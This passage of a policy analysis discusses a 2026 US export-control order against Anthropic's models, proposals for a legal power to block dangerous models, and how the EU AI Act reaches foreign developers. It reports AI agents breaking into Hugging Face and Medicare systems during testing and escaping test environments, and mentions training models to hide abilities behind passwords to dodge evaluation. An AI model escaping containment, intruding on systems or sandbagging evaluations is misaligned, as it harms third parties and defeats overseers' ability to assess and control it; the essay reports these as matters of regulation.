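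A bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration on 18 June, calling the order "a significant new application" of export control powers, as Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post*. They asked whether other companies should expect the same. The controls ended before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful, so the government can threaten to use the power again without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

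### How an order about foreigners stopped use everywhere

The order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. It worked because Anthropic, its managers and the companies that host its models are in the United States. The United States cut off access to Fable 5 in Italy, India and Brazil on the same evening by writing to one company, whereas Italy could not make DeepSeek close its website to Italians.

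The order also blocked most ways of avoiding it. Moving the weights to a foreign data centre would itself have been an export, and serving customers from there would still have given foreigners access. Anthropic probably could not have left the country against the government's wishes either. Publishing the weights would have made them impossible to recall, but it would also have openly defied the order.

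The order did not clearly restrict internal deployment. By Anthropic's account, American employees could have kept using both models inside the company. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they argue that such a ban shuts out most engineers at leading developers, where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. Many foreign-born staff are American citizens, and the deemed-export rule does not normally apply to permanent residents.

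A ban on foreigners, applied exactly as written, also would not have stopped an American criminal from using the jailbreak. The order reduced that risk only because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. If developers start checking nationality, as Greenberg Traurig suggests companies may need to do, the next order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. The government would lose less support at home over such an order, so officials might use the power more readily.

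### What the order could not control

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as access without borders. The Japanese developer Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

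Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. Z.ai may have written its marketing in response to the order, but it cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it. The order gave customers another reason to look abroad, but nobody has measured how many left because of it.

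GLM-5.2 could weaken the order without matching Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same exploit code. If so, stopping Fable 5 did not take away anything that this jailbreak gave attackers. The order may still have protected against worse, undiscovered jailbreaks, because Fable 5's underlying model was much stronger.

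Cybersecurity defenders also lost the model. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Anthropic's rivals had commercial reasons to oppose a power that might be used on them next, but the rivals among the signatories gained nothing from the model's return.

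A country's power to refuse a foreign model does not let it obtain one that the home country is holding back, and foreign governments could not solve this problem by negotiating with Anthropic. When the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the American government on when to give Mythos 5 to more partners in the United States and abroad. The European Union waited a long time for access, while American organisations could use the model to search their own systems for flaws.

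### Voluntary review backed by a threat

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the presidential order made government review of new models voluntary. It also invited developers to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary route.

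OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had a restricted first release, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. This second case makes it less likely that the government was only punishing Anthropic. It also gives a company deciding whether to volunteer two examples of what may happen if it does not. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, calls the result "a de facto licensing regime".

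Developers can hardly plan for a licence with no published criteria. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

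### Proposals for a power in law

Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress to create a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. By the end of the year, several versions of the proposal were circulating.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What the decision could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's letter to California, October 2026 | A court, at the state attorney general's request | Release, internal use or further work |
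| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House | The government | Deployment |
| Senate draft, not yet introduced | The government; the company could challenge it in federal court | Release |

Anthropic's letter to California went furthest, proposing that independent evaluators report risks to the state attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed near (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). OpenAI's recommendations to the governor supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders against risky models.

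Power over internal use would have mattered in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, which OpenAI models caused during testing. But a court can act only after somebody notices the danger, and OpenAI's own staff did not understand what their agents were doing. The proposal therefore depends on the evaluators having close access to the company's work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) suggests a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The government could block models that failed independent safety tests.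 Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a stronger one, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (Common Dreams, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

The draft federal bill is much narrower. It would allow a block only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and it would need a judge's approval. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is correct, the government would have had no case against Fable 5 under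 the bill.

This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it reverses the burden of proof that a safety case places on the developer. Frances Kelsey could not have met this standard in 1961, because she had no proof that thalidomide harmed unborn children. A judge also might not call an unlikely disaster "imminent", even when the expected harm is large. A model with a 1% chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the bill would regulate the companies that wrote it.

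Others object to giving the executive such power at all. In a Cato Institute commentary, Frazier (2026) treats the June order as a case of arbitrary power over which models people may use. Requiring the executive to persuade a judge would address much of this objection, but it would also slow the process, which matters most when a developer is about to publish the weights.

Some critics think the power to block individual models is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei rejects a ban or general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

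Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The Senate draft stalled when members left for the election break, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic was thus disputing the terms of the statutory veto it had asked for, while the government could still use the export power that the company had called unfair.

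## How the EU AI Act reaches developers outside Europe

The American order against Anthropic's models worked because the company and its managers were in the United States. Most leading developers are based outside the European Union, so the EU AI Act relies on their wish to sell there. It is a market-access rule, which foreign companies must meet to sell in the EU. Developers can release a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, without approval under the Act. But since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to take such a model off the European market.

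### Article 2 and recital 22

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the clauses that define the Act's reach. Three of them matter most to foreign developers:

- Article 2(1)(a) covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever the provider is established.
- Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union, meaning people or organisations there that use AI systems in their work.
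- Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the system's output is used in the Union.

An AI system is a product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The output clause covers systems but not models. If a firm in India uses an AI program to rank applicants for a German employer, the firm comes under the Act's rules for systems, but a Californian company that developed the underlying model does not come under the rules for models merely because the ranking is used in Germany.

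The output clause in Article 2 covers any AI output used in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) quotes recital 22, which explains that the clause is meant to stop companies from circumventing the Act. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. The recital's example is a European company that hires a foreign contractor to do a task with an AI system that the Act would class as high-risk. Because the recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", a foreign company whose output reached Europe by accident could argue that it is outside the law.

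The output clause has limited force for now. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules for models and the bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, already apply.

### Placing a model on the market

Under the Act, "placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. DeepSeek's free chatbot therefore meets this definition just as a paid service would.

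In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says a developer places a model on the EU market when, for example, it gives Europeans access through an interface for software developers, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app, or uploads the weights to a public site from which Europeans can download them. Keeping its servers in California therefore does not exempt a developer from the Act.

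The Commission's guidelines also cover models that reach the Union inside another company's product. Suppose a Californian developer sells model access to a Canadian software company, which uses it to build a tool and sells the tool in Spain. The Commission considers the model to be on the Union market once the tool is, and holds the developer responsible as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union, including the use of its model in products meant for sale there, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead and takes on the duties.

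The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disagrees has to be ready to go to court.

### What a foreign provider must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative within it before placing a model on the EU market.

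The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for models. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office. The representative gives officials a contact in Europe, but the Act's fines for breaking the model rules fall on the provider, so having a representative does not give officials access to the provider's money.

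The strictest duties apply to systemic-risk models, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

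A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate the computation before the main training run starts, so it may hear about a foreign model months before anyone can use it. But it cannot refuse permission for the training.

### What open-weight providers are excused from

The Act exempts providers of open-weight models from three of these duties: keeping documentation for authorities, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative. Recital 102 explains that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure. Providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about that data.

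To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and may not charge for it. Licences that limit use to research or require large companies to obtain separate permission do not qualify. Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal Llama models would also disqualify those models.

Systemic-risk models get no such exemption. Publishing a model's weights makes it more transparent but no less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Recital 112 also states that early notification is especially important for models a developer plans to publish, because the provider may find it harder to meet its obligations after an open release.

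A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, does not yet have to meet these requirements.

### Refusal after release

The Commission's powers over models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, run in four steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the provider.
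2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can call on the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider for breaking the rules, ignoring a demand or blocking an evaluation.

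Under the Act, a provider in Europe can start selling a model without waiting for the Commission, whereas under China's licensing system a provider cannot open a chatbot to the public until officials clear it. The European provider must do the safety work itself, but the model stays on sale unless the Commission builds a case for removing it.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. The guidelines partly support this, since the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run. But the Act does not require developers to delay release until they have the result.

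Fines for model providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If such a company earns 15% of its revenue in the Union, losing that market for a year would cost it five times the maximum fine and is therefore the more serious threat. If it earns only 1% of its revenue there, the maximum fine is three times what it earns in the Union in a year, and it may prefer to leave before it breaks any rules.

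### The first information requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. His firm represents foreign providers in the Union. Mondaq gives 29 August, but according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), that is the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed the requests.

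The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients.

In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on companies' statements. It was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

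The dispute then turned to the break-ins that both companies' models had carried out during testing. On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Days later, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

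A further round followed on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

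In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to go on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also want it to check providers' claims, such as those about test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

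The Commission had not announced a breach, a fine or a restriction on any model by late November. Slow enforcement is a weakness in a system that lets models go on sale first, since an open model may already be on thousands of computers by the time officials have read the answers. But the Commission's powers were less than four months old, and it could hardly justify removing a model before it had the facts.

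### Four ways of offering a model

The Act's effect depends on how the model reaches Europeans, if it reaches them at all.

| Case | Is the model on the EU market? | Duties | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Californian company sells it in the EU | Yes | All provider duties, including a representative | Use all its powers |
| The company geoblocks the EU | No, if it also excludes resale there | None for the model | Nothing, unless the model arrives by another route |
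| A company with no EU presence uploads the weights abroad | Yes, if Europeans can download them and the company acts commercially | Copyright policy and training summary; all duties for a systemic-risk model | Demand withdrawal, but not retrieve copies |
| The company uses it only in-house | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The Act handles the first case best. The Californian company would lose its customers, contracts and income in the Union if it refused to cooperate. It has to give Europe's regulator evidence about its safety work even if its own government asks for none.

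If a company geoblocks a model in Europe, the Commission has nothing to refuse. Some Europeans may still reach the model through a VPN, but the company can reasonably argue that it has not supplied them. If it also sells the model to an American software firm that builds it into products for Europe, it would have to exclude such use in its contracts as well as geoblock its own chatbot. The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, so a developer that withholds a model from Europeans but relies on it to run a service they use could still have duties.

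Geoblocking does nothing about cross-border harm either, because the Act gives the Commission no power over sales in other countries.

Uploading a model's weights outside Europe does not avoid the Act, because a public download site usually serves Europeans too. But the Act applies only if the model is supplied as part of a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to win customers for its paid services probably meets that condition, while a student who posts one as a hobby probably does not.

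Someone who modifies an open model rarely becomes responsible for it. Under the Commission's guideline, a modifier counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, far more than most fine-tuning takes. Removing a model's safeguards can take much less computation, so the person who makes it more dangerous may have no duties as a provider.

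### Models used only in-house

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The question matters more since the break-in at Hugging Face, because an internal research model did most of the damage.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not apply to a model that has not gone on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If OpenAI never offers a research model to anyone, it is not that model's provider and has no duty to test or secure it. Huxiu makes this argument and calls the gap a flaw in the law, because a model in testing can already have the abilities of a finished one.

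Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The best evidence for this broader reading is recital 97, which exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect the rights of people in the Union. The next sentence adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Under this reading, the Act could cover a company that uses a model to write the software it sells to Europeans.

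Under its guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, before and after release. If a company sells one version in Europe and keeps a more dangerous version from the same run for internal research, the Act may therefore already cover the internal version.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a position between the two. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that they do apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading would let the Commission investigate the summer's incidents, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers is not supplying a model to customers. The duty to prevent an accident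 would also begin only after one had happened.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points to another possible basis for the Commission's case. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its tests to be isolated, so it could reply that it never chose to test the model in the real world.

The narrow reading is stronger for a model that a company uses only for research, with no link to a product, because the Act's definitions bind courts and its recitals do not. The broader reading is more convincing when the internal model shares a training run with a released one, or when the company needs it to run a product. Frontier developers increasingly use their best models to build their next products, so fewer models may clearly count as research-only.

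Even the broad reading would not give the Commission a full veto. The Commission could demand safety measures and fine a company that refused. But its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model covers only the model's availability on the market, so it would have no effect on a model that nobody outside the company can buy. In practice, the Commission's leverage would be over the products the company sells in Europe.

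### Tactics for avoiding the Act

Yew and colleagues study "avoision", behaviour that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They include only tactics that are lawful, contrary to the Act's aims and worthwhile for the company. One precedent they cite is Chrysler, which in 2001 imported a small vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so it would count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

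The first group of tactics takes a product outside the Act's scope. A company could run an AI system in the United States, have an American employee read its assessments of European loan applicants, and send only the employee's decisions to Europe. It could then argue that Europeans receive a human decision, not AI output. Simple software could do the employee's job. This might work for some systems, though recital 22 would count against it in court. It would not help a developer that sells access to its model in Europe, because the sale brings the developer under the Act.

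The second group of tactics involves misusing exemptions. A company could describe commercial work as scientific research, since the Act does not clearly limit that exemption to non-commercial projects. It could also call a model open while using a restrictive licence or leaving out parts that others need to run it. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after Yew and colleagues presented their paper, set licence conditions that now rule out some of these claims of openness. The research exemption remains more useful to a frontier developer because it could also cover internal models.

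The third group keeps a model in a less strictly regulated category. A developer might stay below 10<sup>25</sup> operations by distilling a small model from a larger one, or spread the training across so many machines that the total is hard to measure. It might also choose tests that make the model look weak, or train it to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password. Researchers have shown that such passwords can work on versions of GPT-4 and Claude.

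Exceeding the computation threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so keeping a model below it gives limited protection. The Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold must show that its model is not among the most advanced, and it cannot rely on its safeguards to avoid the classification. Hidden abilities are harder to deal with because officials would have to find them. The Commission's own test environments will help only if its experts can test the model thoroughly.

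Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence of companies using these tactics against the Act, most of which did not yet apply when they wrote. They cite estimates that compliance can add as much as 17% to development costs and up to €400,000 for some systems. Because €400,000 is a small sum for a frontier developer, avoiding paperwork gives it little reason to use these tactics. It has more reason to avoid systemic-risk status, which exposes its tests and incidents to a regulator that can withdraw the model.

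### Providers with nothing in Europe

The Act covers a provider without European offices or bank accounts, but the Commission may be unable to collect a fine from it. A company that ignores the Act will probably not appoint a representative either, and the penalty for not appointing one is another fine it can ignore. The Italian order against DeepSeek had the same weakness.

The response to the August requests is somewhat more encouraging. Chinese companies were among those asked, and in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to the news site Arab48. The requests on training data went to companies that had stayed out of informal talks, so a formal letter probably prompted some of them to answer. But answering a letter takes little effort, so the replies are weak evidence that a company would withdraw a profitable model.

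If a provider refuses to comply, the Commission has to work through companies with business to lose in Europe. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The same day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). European businesses that build on a foreign model can also complain to the AI Office if the provider does not give them the information they need.

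EU product-safety law lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk, and the AI Act extends that law to AI systems. This could give authorities a legal basis for blocking a chatbot such as DeepSeek's, though the block would have the same gaps as other network blocks.

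## When a company applies one market's rules everywhere

The AI Act gives the Commission no power over a model's sales outside Europe. But a developer that changes a model to meet the Act's duties might sell that version everywhere, because one version is cheaper to make than two. People in Brazil or Kenya would then benefit from rules that their own governments never adopted.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave this pattern its name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). When companies adopt EU rules worldwide of their own accord, she calls the effect de facto. When foreign governments copy EU law, she calls it de jure. For example, the EU made USB-C the common charging port for phones, and Apple dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide. Privacy is the best-known digital case. Several of the largest technology companies applied at least parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),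 the EU's privacy law, in all their markets. It also inspired laws in California and Brazil, according to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*

### Bradford's five conditions

In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she sets out five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The market is so large and wealthy that companies cannot afford to leave it.
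2. Its officials have the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
3. Its rules are strict, so a company that meets them usually meets other countries' rules too.
4. The rules apply to something inelastic, meaning that it cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, while capital can go to another country.
5. Production is non-divisible, meaning that one version for all markets is cheaper or easier than a separate version for each.

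The first four conditions explain why a company would follow EU rules in Europe, and non-divisibility explains why it would also follow them elsewhere. Bradford considers non-divisibility the most important condition in her theory.

Frontier models meet the first condition fairly well. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. Both figures overstate the EU's share because they include countries outside the Union, and Apple's also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. The Centre also argues that digital companies cannot make up for lost European sales elsewhere. A manufacturer can ship unsold goods to another country, but an online service can already take on every customer who wants it, at almost no extra cost. This is less true of frontier models, because every answer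 uses expensive chips, and a developer that is short of chips could use Europe's share to serve customers in other regions.

On the second condition, *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) credits the EU with unusual expertise from years of preparing the AI Act and decades of enforcing product-safety law. But the Commission's powers over models are new, and it still depends heavily on what developers tell it.

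Almada and Radu also found the Act stricter than other countries' practice in some areas, including its duties for systemic-risk models. But strictness alone does not make rules spread. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, yet Bradford points out that technology companies do not adopt them worldwide, because they prefer to be associated with European values.

The fourth condition holds for sales but not for the rest of a developer's work. Europeans stay in Europe, and the Act applies to any model sold to them, wherever its servers are. But the developer can still train the model, test it and use it in-house elsewhere, or decide not to sell to Europeans at all.

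### Which measures belong to the model

Whether a developer can apply different rules to a frontier model in different markets depends on what those rules make it change. Some measures alter the weights, which all customers share, while others change the service around the weights, which can treat a request from Paris differently from one from Toronto.

| Measure | Part of | How it could differ by country |
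|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | The model | Only by training a second model |
| Safety training | The model | By retraining a copy for one market and testing that copy too |
| Tests before release | The model | The results apply everywhere, but the developer could release the model abroad before it has them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The service | By the user's apparent location |
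| Labels on AI-made content | The service | By location |
| Age checks | The service | By location |

Training data is the hardest part of a model to vary by market. If European law required a developer to leave out certain personal data or copyrighted books, the developer would have to train a second model to keep using them elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this early forking: changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. Companies that build products on someone else's model cannot fork it, as Almada and Radu point out, so they inherit the supplier's choices.

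Safety training comes after pretraining and costs much less, so a developer could make a European version from the same base model, much as Perplexity made its own version of DeepSeek's R1. The developer would then have to test and update two models.

A company that tests a model before release cannot confine what it learns to one country. If European rules lead a developer to discover that its model helps people make biological weapons, it knows that the copies it sells in Canada do the same. Its managers would find it hard to justify fixing only the European version, and a court might hold that decision against them after an accident.

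A developer could easily switch on a filter only for European traffic, just as Anthropic put stronger filters on Fable 5 than on Mythos 5. This weakens the Brussels effect as a protection against the gravest harms, because developers rely heavily on filters to block help with weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that has already built such a filter may leave it on everywhere to protect its reputation. But filters also block some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new one did, which gives developers a commercial reason to use them only in countries that require them.

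Companies can limit labels to one market just as easily. Since August 2026 the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable form, though providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply, according to The Legal 500. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would show labels in other countries too, because removing them might look dishonest.

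Law and reputation can also make a product non-divisible. Bradford's legal example is a global merger, which companies cannot complete in some countries and abandon in others. Publishing a model's weights is similar, since everyone receives the same file, with any safety training that the developer added for Europe. Reputation matters because customers elsewhere may resent a company that protects Europeans better than it protects them.

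When a rule makes a product worse, concern for reputation discourages companies from applying it everywhere. The Centre for European Reform gives several examples of changes that companies limited to Europe. Microsoft sold versions of Windows there without its own media player or browser, and Meta offered paid subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising. Few customers wanted the special versions of Windows, so Microsoft had no reason to offer them anywhere else.

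### The company's choice in numbers

Suppose a model earns 100 worldwide, 25 of it in a regulated market. Complying with that market's rules costs 5. If the developer applies the rules everywhere, it loses another 2 in sales elsewhere, for example because the model refuses more requests. Making a separate version for the regulated market costs 6 instead.

| Case | One version everywhere | Two versions | Withhold from the regulated market |
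|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 − 5 − 2 = 93 | 100 − 5 − 6 = 89 | 75 |
| A separate version costs 1 | 93 | 100 − 5 − 1 = 94 | 75 |
| Compliance costs 30 | 100 − 30 − 2 = 68 | 100 − 30 − 6 = 64 | 75 |

With the starting numbers, the developer does best by selling one version everywhere, so the rules spread to other markets. If a separate version costs only 1, as it might when the rules concern labels or filters, the developer makes two versions and the rules protect only the regulated market. If compliance costs 30, more than the regulated market is worth, the developer withholds the model there.

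A developer does better with one version than two if the sales it would lose elsewhere are worth less than the cost of a separate version. The cost of compliance doesn't affect this choice, because the developer pays it either way. But stricter rules often make a product less attractive, which increases the lost sales. If those rose from 2 to 8, one version would leave the developer with 87 and two versions with 89. A regulator can therefore make its rules too strict to spread to other markets, even if the company would still accept them in the regulator's own market.

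The size of the regulated market matters too. If it provided only 5 of the 100, the developer would keep 95 after withholding the model, and would rather withhold it than spend 7 on complying. A shortage of chips also makes withholding more attractive. A developer that could sell half of the capacity serving the regulated market to customers elsewhere at the same price would keep 87.5 after withholding, so with one version it would accept compliance costs of at most 10.5, instead of 23.

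This reasoning applies only to requirements a developer can meet. A refusal changes nothing abroad unless the developer alters the model to get the refusal lifted. If the EU withdrew a model from its market because nobody knew how to make it safe, the company would go on selling the same model in every other country, as in the last column of the table.

### The game between governments and companies

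A developer can also ignore the rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game in which the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces its rules more aggressively, for instance by extending them to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company may leave the market, as Google and Meta left China when they would not accept its censorship laws. A country can therefore end up with no regulation, with compliance, with partial evasion or without the product. DeepSeek's open website in Italy was a case of partial evasion.

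With the numbers above, the Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover comes to 3 if the company sells nothing else. That is less than the 7 it costs to comply with one version everywhere, so the fine alone would not persuade a company that cares only about money. If the Commission also shut the company out of Europe for a year, the punishment would cost it 28 in total, and it would do better to comply if it thought the chance of being punished was above 25%.

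Lancieri and colleagues next consider many governments and companies at once, and describe four possible results:

- Many countries keep their own rules and accept some evasion. This works well if it is cheap to adapt a product to each.
- One powerful market sets the standard for everyone, which is the Brussels effect.
- Governments harmonise their rules by treaty, by recognising one another's decisions or by coordinating as they write them.
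- Countries insist on incompatible rules whatever the cost, so companies must build separate products or abandon some markets.

Companies have a strong interest in avoiding the last result. Suppose four markets each provide 25, each has rules that cost 5 to meet, and the rules conflict so that the developer needs three extra versions at 6 each. The total cost is 38, which leaves 62. One common set of rules costing 5 would leave 95. The saving explains why companies may support harmonisation, but not how strict the common rules would be. Lancieri and colleagues fear that companies will use the process to win weak rules.

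In 2025 they considered both a Brussels effect and global harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments tie AI to security and industrial policy. They expected countries to set their own policies on areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where it benefited them. Their evidence included a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Since then California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, so the American position is less uniformly permissive than they expected. According to Uuk, the EU was still hoping in November 2026 for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections.

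### Models that came late to Europe

The best data on withholding come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the American release, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

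The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case. They attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a lack of computing power or local-language support. The total of 68 seems to count the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26.

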